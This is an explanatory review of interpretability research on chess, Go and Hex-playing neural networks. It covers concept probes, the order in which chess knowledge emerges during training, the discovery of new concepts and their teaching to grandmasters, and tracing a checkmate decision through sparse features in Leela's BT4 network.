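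Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting pieces. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% in ordinary chess to 72%, which they take as a sign that the network memorises patterns. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary chess, so some of the drop may come from them rather than the network.

### The order in which chess knowledge appears

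To find out which concepts matter to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value network's output from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the value of a concept, and the function tanh squeezes the total into the range −1 to +1, the same range as the value network's output. The first version used only the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. With invented weights of 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight, and b = 0, a player who is a knight up and a pawn down gets tanh(0.4), or about 0.38.

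Dividing each fitted weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, and by 128,000 steps these values had settled close to the ones in chess textbooks.

McGrath and colleagues then repeated the analysis with six of Stockfish's broader concepts. In the published version, which averages three training runs, material and space gained measurable weight first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000. In the preprint, material appears at 16,000 steps and space much later. Material comes before king safety and mobility in both versions, so that part of the order is more reliable than the exact timing.

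Opening knowledge came soon after. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. It then adopted the two most popular human first moves, advancing the king's pawn (e4) or the queen's pawn (d4) two squares, within about 30,000 steps. The combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies to e4 rose from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Smaller refinements continued for hundreds of thousands of steps.

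AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed its choices, while human players broadened theirs. Most of the earliest recorded human games begin with e4, and other first moves became common only later.

The network's openings improved at about the time many concepts became readable, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that it needed the concepts to recognise good openings. This is plausible, but something else could have caused both changes. The timing also depends on the training settings, such as how often self-play switches to the newest network.

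Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. He thought the version from 64,000 steps handled king safety better, and the one from 128,000 identified more accurately which attacks would succeed. His observations match the order of the fitted weights, with material first and king safety later.

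### Words from Go commentary

Go has no hand-written evaluation to supply a list of concepts, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human commentary in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers and kept the 9,524 on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular word. They tested 30 common Go terms and, as a control, 60 ordinary words.

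One of the two probed networks had learned to imitate human moves and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other came from ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The probe's score, called AUC, is the chance that it rates a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment does not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

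| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | empty space that one side surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Territory | empty space that one side controls | 0.63 | 0.66 |
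| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms averaged 0.68 in the imitation network and 0.70 in ELF OpenGo. They were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and the trained imitation network gave significantly better results than an untrained copy. Comments are an unreliable record of what is on the board, because reviewers seldom mention what is obvious. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.98. These patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers, while the commentary terms were easiest to predict from later ones.

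Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns for the probe to detect, and the imitation network also often misplayed them.

A high score shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the word, which may be simpler than the concept. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, above almost every Go term, presumably because reviewers use it in particular kinds of position. Similarly, a probe could predict "fuseki", the term for the opening, by detecting a nearly empty board.

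### Two tests in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether probes could detect a concept in a Hex-playing program and whether the program's play was consistent with it. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The program was a version of AlphaZero for a 9-by-9 board.

They chose nine patterns from guides for Hex players. The simplest, the bridge, is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent cannot separate the pieces. Seven patterns involve connecting or blocking pieces in this way. The other two involve cells that neither player should fill, such as a dead cell, which cannot affect the result whoever takes it.

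For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards per pattern. Some contained the pattern, and others had the same pieces scattered around the board. As a baseline, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They subtracted the probes' accuracy on these shuffled boards from their accuracy on the real ones.

The behavioural test used 100 boards per pattern. On the boards for the seven connecting and blocking patterns, the program could win only by answering the opponent's attack correctly. In the bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program must fill the other. For the remaining two patterns, the program passed if it never filled a useless cell while playing the game out against itself.

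By the end of training, the program could use all seven connecting and blocking patterns to win, and probes could generally detect them better than on shuffled boards. But its play began to improve about halfway through training, before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues attribute the earlier improvement in play to search, which can find the right reply to an attack on a bridge before the network has learned it. The pass rate of the policy network alone also rose later than that of the search.

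Ladders were an exception. Probes detected both ladder patterns easily, but they also did well on the shuffled boards. Ladders run along the edges, where they can take only a few forms, so a probe may recognise them by location alone. Without the shuffled boards, the probes' success would have looked like strong evidence that the network represented ladders.

The tests also gave conflicting results for useless cells. Probes could detect them to some extent, but the fully trained program still played on them in about a quarter of the tests. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so wasting a move in a won game doesn't reduce the reward. In one such position, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games against itself. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that the network cannot recognise a useless cell.

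A network can also pass a test without representing the concept being tested. In the tests of the seven connecting and blocking patterns, the opponent was always about to complete a winning chain, so a general habit of blocking such chains might be enough to pass many of the tests.

### Readable information may go unused

The main objection to probing is that a network may not use the information a probe finds in it, and *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) raises this objection about piece counts. Human players treat a lead in pieces as a sign of who is winning, but finding the count in a network does not show that the network uses it that way. The probe may also be detecting something that usually occurs with the concept, as with "opponents" in the Go comments. Testing on new positions does not solve this problem if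 the two also occur together there.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one partly addresses the objection. Random weights combine the input in thousands of ways, so a probe may find a combination that matches the concept by luck. If the probe scores much higher on the trained network, training made the concept easier to detect. This makes it more likely that the network uses the concept, but the improvement could be a side effect of learning something else.

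Behavioural tests show whether the program can act as the concept requires, but not whether its moves depend on the activations the probe reads. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program played badly on the boards where the probe failed, which would have linked the two results more closely.

Interventions test this link directly. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a simple method for a network that predicts moves in a board game. A probe that detects a piece of a certain colour on a certain square has a list of weights w, which is also a direction in the space of activations. Researchers add this direction to the original activations h:

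ĥ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, leaves only the direction, and α sets the strength of the change. If the network uses the information, its predicted moves should change as if the piece were there. Steering also works on broader chess concepts. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) changed many of the moves that Leela's network chose by steering it away from concepts linked to safe play.

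Changing one chess concept without changing others is difficult. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king, so the change affects at least two concepts. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but risks creating unrealistic combinations.

### Why a list of concepts does not explain a choice

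Even if the network uses every concept that probes can detect, knowing those concepts does not explain why it ranks one move above another. Suppose one move wins a pawn but weakens the king, changing material by +1 and king safety by −1. Another move leaves material unchanged and improves king safety by 1. If material has a weight of 0.3 and king safety 0.1, the first move scores 0.2 and the second 0.1. If both weights are 0.2, the first scores 0 and the second 0.2, so the ranking reverses. Probes would detect the same concepts in both cases.

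McGrath and colleagues estimated weights of this kind, but each one is an average over 100,000 positions, so it can't show how a concept's importance changes from one position to another. King safety, for example, usually matters more when the queens are on the board than in an endgame. The weights also describe only the value network, and the policy network may weigh the same information differently.

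Networks can probably prefer different moves even when probes detect much the same concepts in them. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's two main replies are a pawn move (a6) and a knight move (Nf6), which experts consider about equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave the pawn move probabilities of 89% and 86%, and two others gave the knight move 93% and 89%. Concept scores hardly differed between the two runs that McGrath and colleagues probed.

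A network can also stop representing a concept before its last layer. Probes could predict Stockfish's imbalance score, which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last one. The score's weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation was close to zero.

The second half of the network is harder to explain. Since most concept scores level off by about layer 10, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select moves or compute features that aren't on their list. They also automatically split the activations into recurring patterns, without naming any concepts in advance. They could interpret some of the patterns in early layers, such as one showing which squares a piece can reach along a diagonal, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained.

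## Has the network learned ideas that human players lack?

Most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers match no concept that researchers have looked for, and some could be ideas that chess players don't have. A probe cannot find such an idea, because researchers must name a concept and label examples of it before they fit the probe.

Surprising moves don't settle whether a network has learned ideas that human players lack, either. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, recall AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's team estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. But AlphaGo examined far more positions than a person can, so it may have found the move by calculation rather than through a new idea.

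In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They name three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. All four players improved, but the experiment was small and it was hard to separate knowledge from calculation.

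### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they put one layer's activations into a table, with one row per position, and calculated the table's rank.

The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. If three positions had the activations (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), the third row would be the sum of the first two, so the rank would be 2. Schut and colleagues use the rank as a rough measure of the number of concepts.

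| Games | Raw input | Layer 19 (last shared layer) | Layer 23 (policy head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

The rank for AlphaZero's games is about 5% higher than for human games in layer 19 and 3% higher in layer 23. The raw inputs have almost the same rank for both sets of games, so Schut and colleagues argue that a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference.

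That argument is incomplete because the input's rank depends on how the pieces vary square by square, while the network also responds to how they relate to each other. AlphaZero may often reach arrangements that people avoid, and these could produce activations that human games don't, even if a grandmaster would understand the arrangements at once. Both sets of games also went through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison doesn't measure what human players know. The comparison gave the researchers a reason to search layers 19 and 23, but it is weak evidence of superhuman knowledge.

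### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z. But the examples used to find the weights come from AlphaZero's search instead of human labels.

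The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart. From AlphaZero's games, they kept the positions in which the two policy networks preferred different moves. Those disagreements probably reflect something the network learned late in training.

They then ran MCTS on each position and compared the line of play it preferred with one it rejected, meaning a line with a lower value or fewer visits. They ignored pairs that the search rated about equally. For the remaining pairs, they solved this problem:

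minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every ply t

Here zₜ⁺ stands for the activations t plies into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ for those at the same depth in the rejected line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. (A vector made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice it needs a minimum difference.)

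Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one ply, the activations are (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 0) in the rejected one. After two plies, they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line a higher score after each ply, 2 to 1 and then 3 to 1. The vector (0, 1, 0) does not, because the preferred line's second activation equals the rejected line's after one ply and is lower after two.

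The researchers added rejected lines that follow the preferred line for a few plies before leaving it. These lines share more with the preferred line, so fewer vectors can separate them from it by chance. For plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality so that the concept is weaker in the preferred line.

Layer 19 has thousands of activations, so many vectors can still satisfy the conditions. Some represent familiar ideas, and others apply only to the position they came from.

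### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a concept can help another network. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets. Their student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero's network, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished network in less than 20% of test positions. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training set, then checked how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

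Students trained on prototypes improved much more than control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on the concept's test positions as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The students learned from the finished network's policy output, so whatever they learned must be in the network itself. That may not be one distinct idea, because students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may be more instructive examples of good chess.

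The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which the activations vary in each set of games, then tried to rebuild the concept vector from k of them:

novelty = error with k directions from human games − error with k directions from AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty score would be 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

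A concept can pass the novelty filter even if players know it, because they may seldom get the chance to use it or may avoid it because it is hard to carry out. The comparison probably also favours AlphaZero's directions, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since any complex idea is related to more general ones that players already know.

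### The grandmaster study

The four players were in the top 0.004% of ranked players worldwide. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's Lichess post about the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well because he had co-written the study by McGrath and colleagues.

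In Phase 1, each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In Phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In Phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. Each player received different concepts, 13 in total.

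Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total includes the Phase 1 puzzles twice because Phase 2 repeated them. Each player saw only about 24 to 32 different positions.

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
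| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct if Phase 3 had included 16 puzzles.)

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Each side has made one extra move, so the only difference on the board is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

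In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. In this sequence, White gives up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or 9 points for 7 on the usual count.

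The sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, where it makes the king vulnerable, but loses if the pawn is still on h7. The bishop's detour therefore determines whether the sacrifice works eight plies later.

A second puzzle for the same concept also begins with a quiet move, this time by the queen. Ten plies later, White sacrifices a pawn beside its own king to open the position. In both puzzles, White improves a piece's placement and prepares an unusual sacrifice for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3.

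Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero. They compared the concept's vector with those for familiar concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples but don't define the concept. They roughly describe another concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board. In their example of it, most players would continue attacking Black's king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

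### Did the players learn new concepts?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but the standard error cannot be so small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of changes that fits those results has a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The players probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

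The improvement may also have little to do with the particular concepts. The student networks were compared with a control group trained on random positions, but the players had no control group. After studying AlphaZero's moves, a grandmaster might just look harder for quiet, odd-looking ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for ideas that aren't obvious. Still, three of the four players missed at least two thirds of the first puzzles, so they could have gained a lot from a general hint. Phase 3 could have included puzzles on concepts the player had not studied, to show how much of the gain was general.

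The concepts came from positions where two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and a player's answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A player's score could therefore improve because the player got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices. Random assignment kept the researchers from deliberately putting easier puzzles in Phase 3, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could still be easier by chance.

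The Lichess blogger doubts that the players lacked the concepts. Provoking a weak pawn move is a standard idea, as Schut and colleagues agree, but to see why it matters in the bishop puzzle, a player has to find the queen sacrifice several moves ahead and judge the resulting position correctly. The blogger suggests that grandmasters often spot the right idea but reject it because they miss one critical move. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, similarly finds that the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players to follow, though this applies especially to non-experts.

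Calculation and knowledge are hard to separate here, because a player with a better sense of when such a sacrifice works would need to calculate less. The study might have separated them by showing players the final position of each line and asking who stood better. Players who judged it correctly probably missed the move because they failed to calculate the line, while a missing idea would be more likely if they misjudged it even with the whole line in front of them.

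Schut and colleagues offer a different explanation for the players' mistakes. People learn which ideas usually matter in a given type of position and may not consider others, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Human players also choose moves that exploit an opponent's limited time or energy, so they may know the idea behind AlphaZero's move and still prefer a more practical move.

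A player could learn something new without learning what the vector represents. The players saw moves and worked out their own explanations, which may only partly match the vector's pattern of weights across thousands of activations. One player praised the queen move in the second puzzle for ordinary reasons, saying that it protected a pawn and stopped a knight move. Outsiders cannot check whether the players found the later moves for the intended reasons, because the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

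The paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept and states that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. The search covered only concepts that a weighted sum can detect, and it looked for one concept per plan, although a plan may depend on several. Lomasov and colleagues add that the analysis covered only standard chess positions, so the concepts may not carry over to Chess960.

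### Later attempts

AlphaZero's code and games are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the study exactly. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the same kind of contrast to Leela's network, and its code was released. The method splits activations into sparse features, some of which should differ between preferred and rejected lines. A probe on these features could barely tell the two kinds of line apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.58, and guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced set. The features Poupart interpreted involved familiar ideas, such as protecting pieces and threats by rooks. The probe's weak result doesn't contradict the AlphaZero result, because one probe had to work across many unrelated plans. No players took part, so the study didn't test the teaching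 result.

Press and Golubev tried to explain engine moves without reading activations. They had language models write yes-or-no rules, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", and kept those that held more often in winning positions than in losing ones. From these, they chose the rules that best distinguished positions after an engine's preferred move from positions after a weaker one. They tested each rule on eight new positions of each kind and on eight similar positions in which a later mistake had lost the advantage. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

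The best model's rules averaged 0.296, up from 0.031 when the same model proposed explanations directly, but tossing a coin for each position would average about 0.35. Many rules also held after the later mistake, so they did not capture what made the position good. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups in one case but failed on the third. A concept vector can also pick up an accidental difference between a few lines, which is why the test on unseen prototypes matters. Press and Golubev do not claim that their rules reproduce the engine's reasoning, so the rules' low scores show how hard the engine's preferences are to put into words, not that the ideas are new.

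Go offers broader evidence that people can learn from these programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that after superhuman programs appeared, human players improved as they moved away from traditional strategies. But those programs combine a network with search, so the players' improvement doesn't show that the network alone had learned the new ideas.

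## Can one decision be traced from the board to the move?

Probes and concept vectors can show that a network's activations contain an idea, but not how the network gets from a given position to a move. To explain one decision, researchers have to find the parts of the calculation that mattered, work out what each part detects, and check by changing those parts. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this on BT4, a Leela network with 15 transformer layers, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They found parts that respond to recognisable facts about the board, and changing these parts usually shifted the network's move probabilities in the expected direction. But the parts explain only some of each choice, and the best-documented case is a position that the network handles unusually badly.

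### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The small network that processes each square between attention steps is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of its neurons computes one number per square. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives two reasons why it is difficult to interpret a neuron by looking for a common pattern in the squares where it is most active: neurons are seldom at zero, and the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

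The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more patterns than it has neurons, so it spreads each pattern over several neurons. With two neurons, for example, it could represent three patterns as the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If only one pattern occurs at a time, later layers can tell them apart, but each neuron responds to two of them and is hard to interpret on its own.

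### Replacing a layer with sparse features

A transcoder imitates an MLP with a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied the method to language models. For each square, the transcoder takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

W_E contains one input direction for each sparse feature. The first equation scores how strongly x points in each direction, keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second multiplies each remaining score by that feature's output direction, a column of W_D, and adds the results. The terms b_E and b_D are constants. Training brings ŷ close to the MLP's real output y, while the chess network's weights stay fixed.

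Suppose the transcoder has four features with scores of 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 1.5, and K is 2. It keeps 3.0 and 1.5, so its output is 3.0 times the second feature's direction plus 1.5 times the fourth's. If the second feature detects pinned knights and the fourth detects squares that a bishop attacks, a person can understand what the layer computed. Lin and colleagues used 16,384 features for each of BT4's MLPs and set K to 30. Training doesn't require the features to mean anything to people, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they do.

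Attention needs its own replacement. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that one attention head may do several jobs and several heads may share one job. Their method, called Lorsa, replaces a layer's few large heads with thousands of small ones, of which only a few are active on any square. Each small head collects a single number for square i:

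z(i) = Σ A(i,j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is the number the head reads from square j, and A(i,j) is the attention weight that square i gives to square j. The head writes its output direction on square i with strength z(i). Because z(i) is a sum over squares, researchers can see how much each square contributed to it. If a head on h7 gives d3 a weight of 0.8 and g7 a weight of 0.2, and reads 2.0 from d3 and 0.1 from g7, then z(h7) is 1.62, of which 1.60 came from d3.

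It is harder to tell why a head attends to d3. In Lorsa, groups of heads share the queries and keys that set the attention weights, which He and colleagues consider a significant limitation. Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 of these small heads per layer and call them features too.

### What the features in Leela's network detect

Three chess players, rated above 1000, 2000 and 2100, scored samples of features and neurons from 1 to 5. They judged how consistent each one's activations were and how complex the pattern was:

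| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players saw where the attention features were active but not which squares the information came from, so those features may be easier to interpret than their score suggests.

The gap in interpretability between features and neurons may depend on which activations the raters see. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied a language model and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. They found that the strongest activations of single neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Neurons did worse only when the examples covered their whole range of activations.

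Chess also allows a stricter test, because code can check whether a pattern is on the board. For 21 features, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule to match their interpretation and tested it on up to 1,000 activations. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. (Layers run from 0 to 14.)

| What the rule checks | Layer | Precision | Recall |
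|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square that an opponent's rook covers along its row | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Target of the opponent queen's threat of mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
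| Start square of the move the network prefers | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| End square of the move the network prefers | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The simple features fit their rules almost perfectly, but for some tactical features, about a third of the activations don't fit. A rule can also be broader than the interpretation of its feature. Lin and colleagues describe the layer-13 feature as a target for checkmate, but their rule tests only for check.

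They attribute low recall partly to feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide up one broad concept. The broad concept is then too general a description of each feature. For example, a feature that was active only when a knight was about to leave g1 would have 100% precision as a "start square" feature, but "knight leaving g1" would describe it much better.

### Finding the features behind a move

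With 30 active features per square in each of 15 MLPs and 15 attention layers, BT4 has about 57,600 active features in any position, counting each square separately. To find the ones that matter for a particular move, Lin and colleagues change the residual stream h (the running total for each square) one feature at a time:

h̃ = h + α · a · w

Here a is the feature's activation and w is its output direction. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and the researchers record how much the move's probability changes.

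For their main case, the researchers kept the 200 features with the largest influence on each move, less than 0.4% of the total. They connected two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one's activation by more than 10%. They call the resulting map a reasoning pathway.

The original network does all the computing after each change, and the replacement layers only supply the directions, so small errors in their imitation of it don't build up from layer to layer. But the pathway cannot include anything the replacement layers miss, and a feature can look unimportant if other features carry the same information.

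### A checkmate the network rates second

In the main case, White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, so the king cannot take it. Black's rook on f7 cannot take it either, because Black's knight on g7 blocks the way. BT4 gives this move, Qxh7+, a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to capturing the knight with a pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1% to another queen capture (Qxd7).

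Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and receive information from d3, the bishop's square. When Lin and colleagues cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. So the network uses this information about the bishop, but removing it from these features reduced the move's probability by less than a fifth.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the same information is spread across many layers. The three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random pairs average 0.17. Setting α to −2, which reverses each feature's signal instead of just removing it, lowered Qxh7+ to 0.7%. The reversed signals could cancel copies from other features, which would explain the drop. Reversing the signals may also put the network in a state that no real position produces, so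 the result doesn't show how much the three features normally contribute.

**The rook.** The layer-0 feature for a rook's coverage is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn too. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%, and four later features on h7 switched off, including one for a knight that blocks a rook's protection. This is the clearest of the three results because the network became less likely to play a move that would fail if the rook really protected h7. Copying an unrelated feature of the same strength to h7 would show how much of the drop came from disturbing that square.

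**The pawn.** White also has a pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Removing it from the board, or removing only the layer-0 feature that detects it, makes the network choose the mate:

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The two interventions agree because the feature detects the player's pawns with perfect precision and recall. This agreement shows how the network represents the pawn, but not why the pawn matters.

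Lin and colleagues propose that the network overrates defence. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and without that pawn, a later feature linked to queen exchanges falls by 37%. This feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52), so they conclude that the network now treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. A second feature, for checks by an enemy rook or queen, moves from g2 to g7, which they think makes fxg7+ look dangerous.

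Tests of both steps found small effects. Reversing the queen-exchange feature raised Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63. Copying the check feature to g7 lowered fxg7+ by about 3 points, while removing the pawn lowered it by more than 35. If the explanation is right, Qxd7 should also become more attractive, since it moves the queen too. Reversing the queen-exchange feature raised Qxd7 by 2.03 points, but removing the pawn almost eliminated it.

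The pawn seems to have mainly supported the alternatives to Qxh7+, judging by the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. Without the pawn, the score for Qxh7+ rose from 2.04 to 3.59, while fxg7+ fell from 2.26 to −2.29 and Qxd7 from 1.95 to −1.42. Those two drops alone would have raised the probability of Qxh7+ to about 73%. Some of this change may be justified, because a move that leaves an unprotected queen on h3 could really be worse.

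The pawn therefore causes the network's hesitation, but most of the route from the pawn to the moves remains untraced. One reasonable hypothesis is that the network overrates defence, which would fit the finding by Sandmann and colleagues that steering Leela away from safe play changes many of its moves. The position is also far from typical, since BT4 found the right move in 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

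Lin and colleagues describe four other decisions in less detail. In one, BT4 gives 42.7% to Ne5, a knight sacrifice that is the only move to keep White's advantage. The features behind it involve opening a file for a rook, a possible queen check on f7 and a likely reply by Black. In another, features for a later mating move influence the first move, which bears on whether the network looks ahead. The researchers measured the effects that link the features in these pathways, but what the pathways mean in chess terms depends on the features' labels, which they didn't test here with targeted changes like those on h7.

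### Different moves, different squares

The pathways for rival moves share few features. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number of different features across the two lists. If the lists share 13 features, they contain 187 different ones, so the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%.

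| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features per 100 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First choice leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
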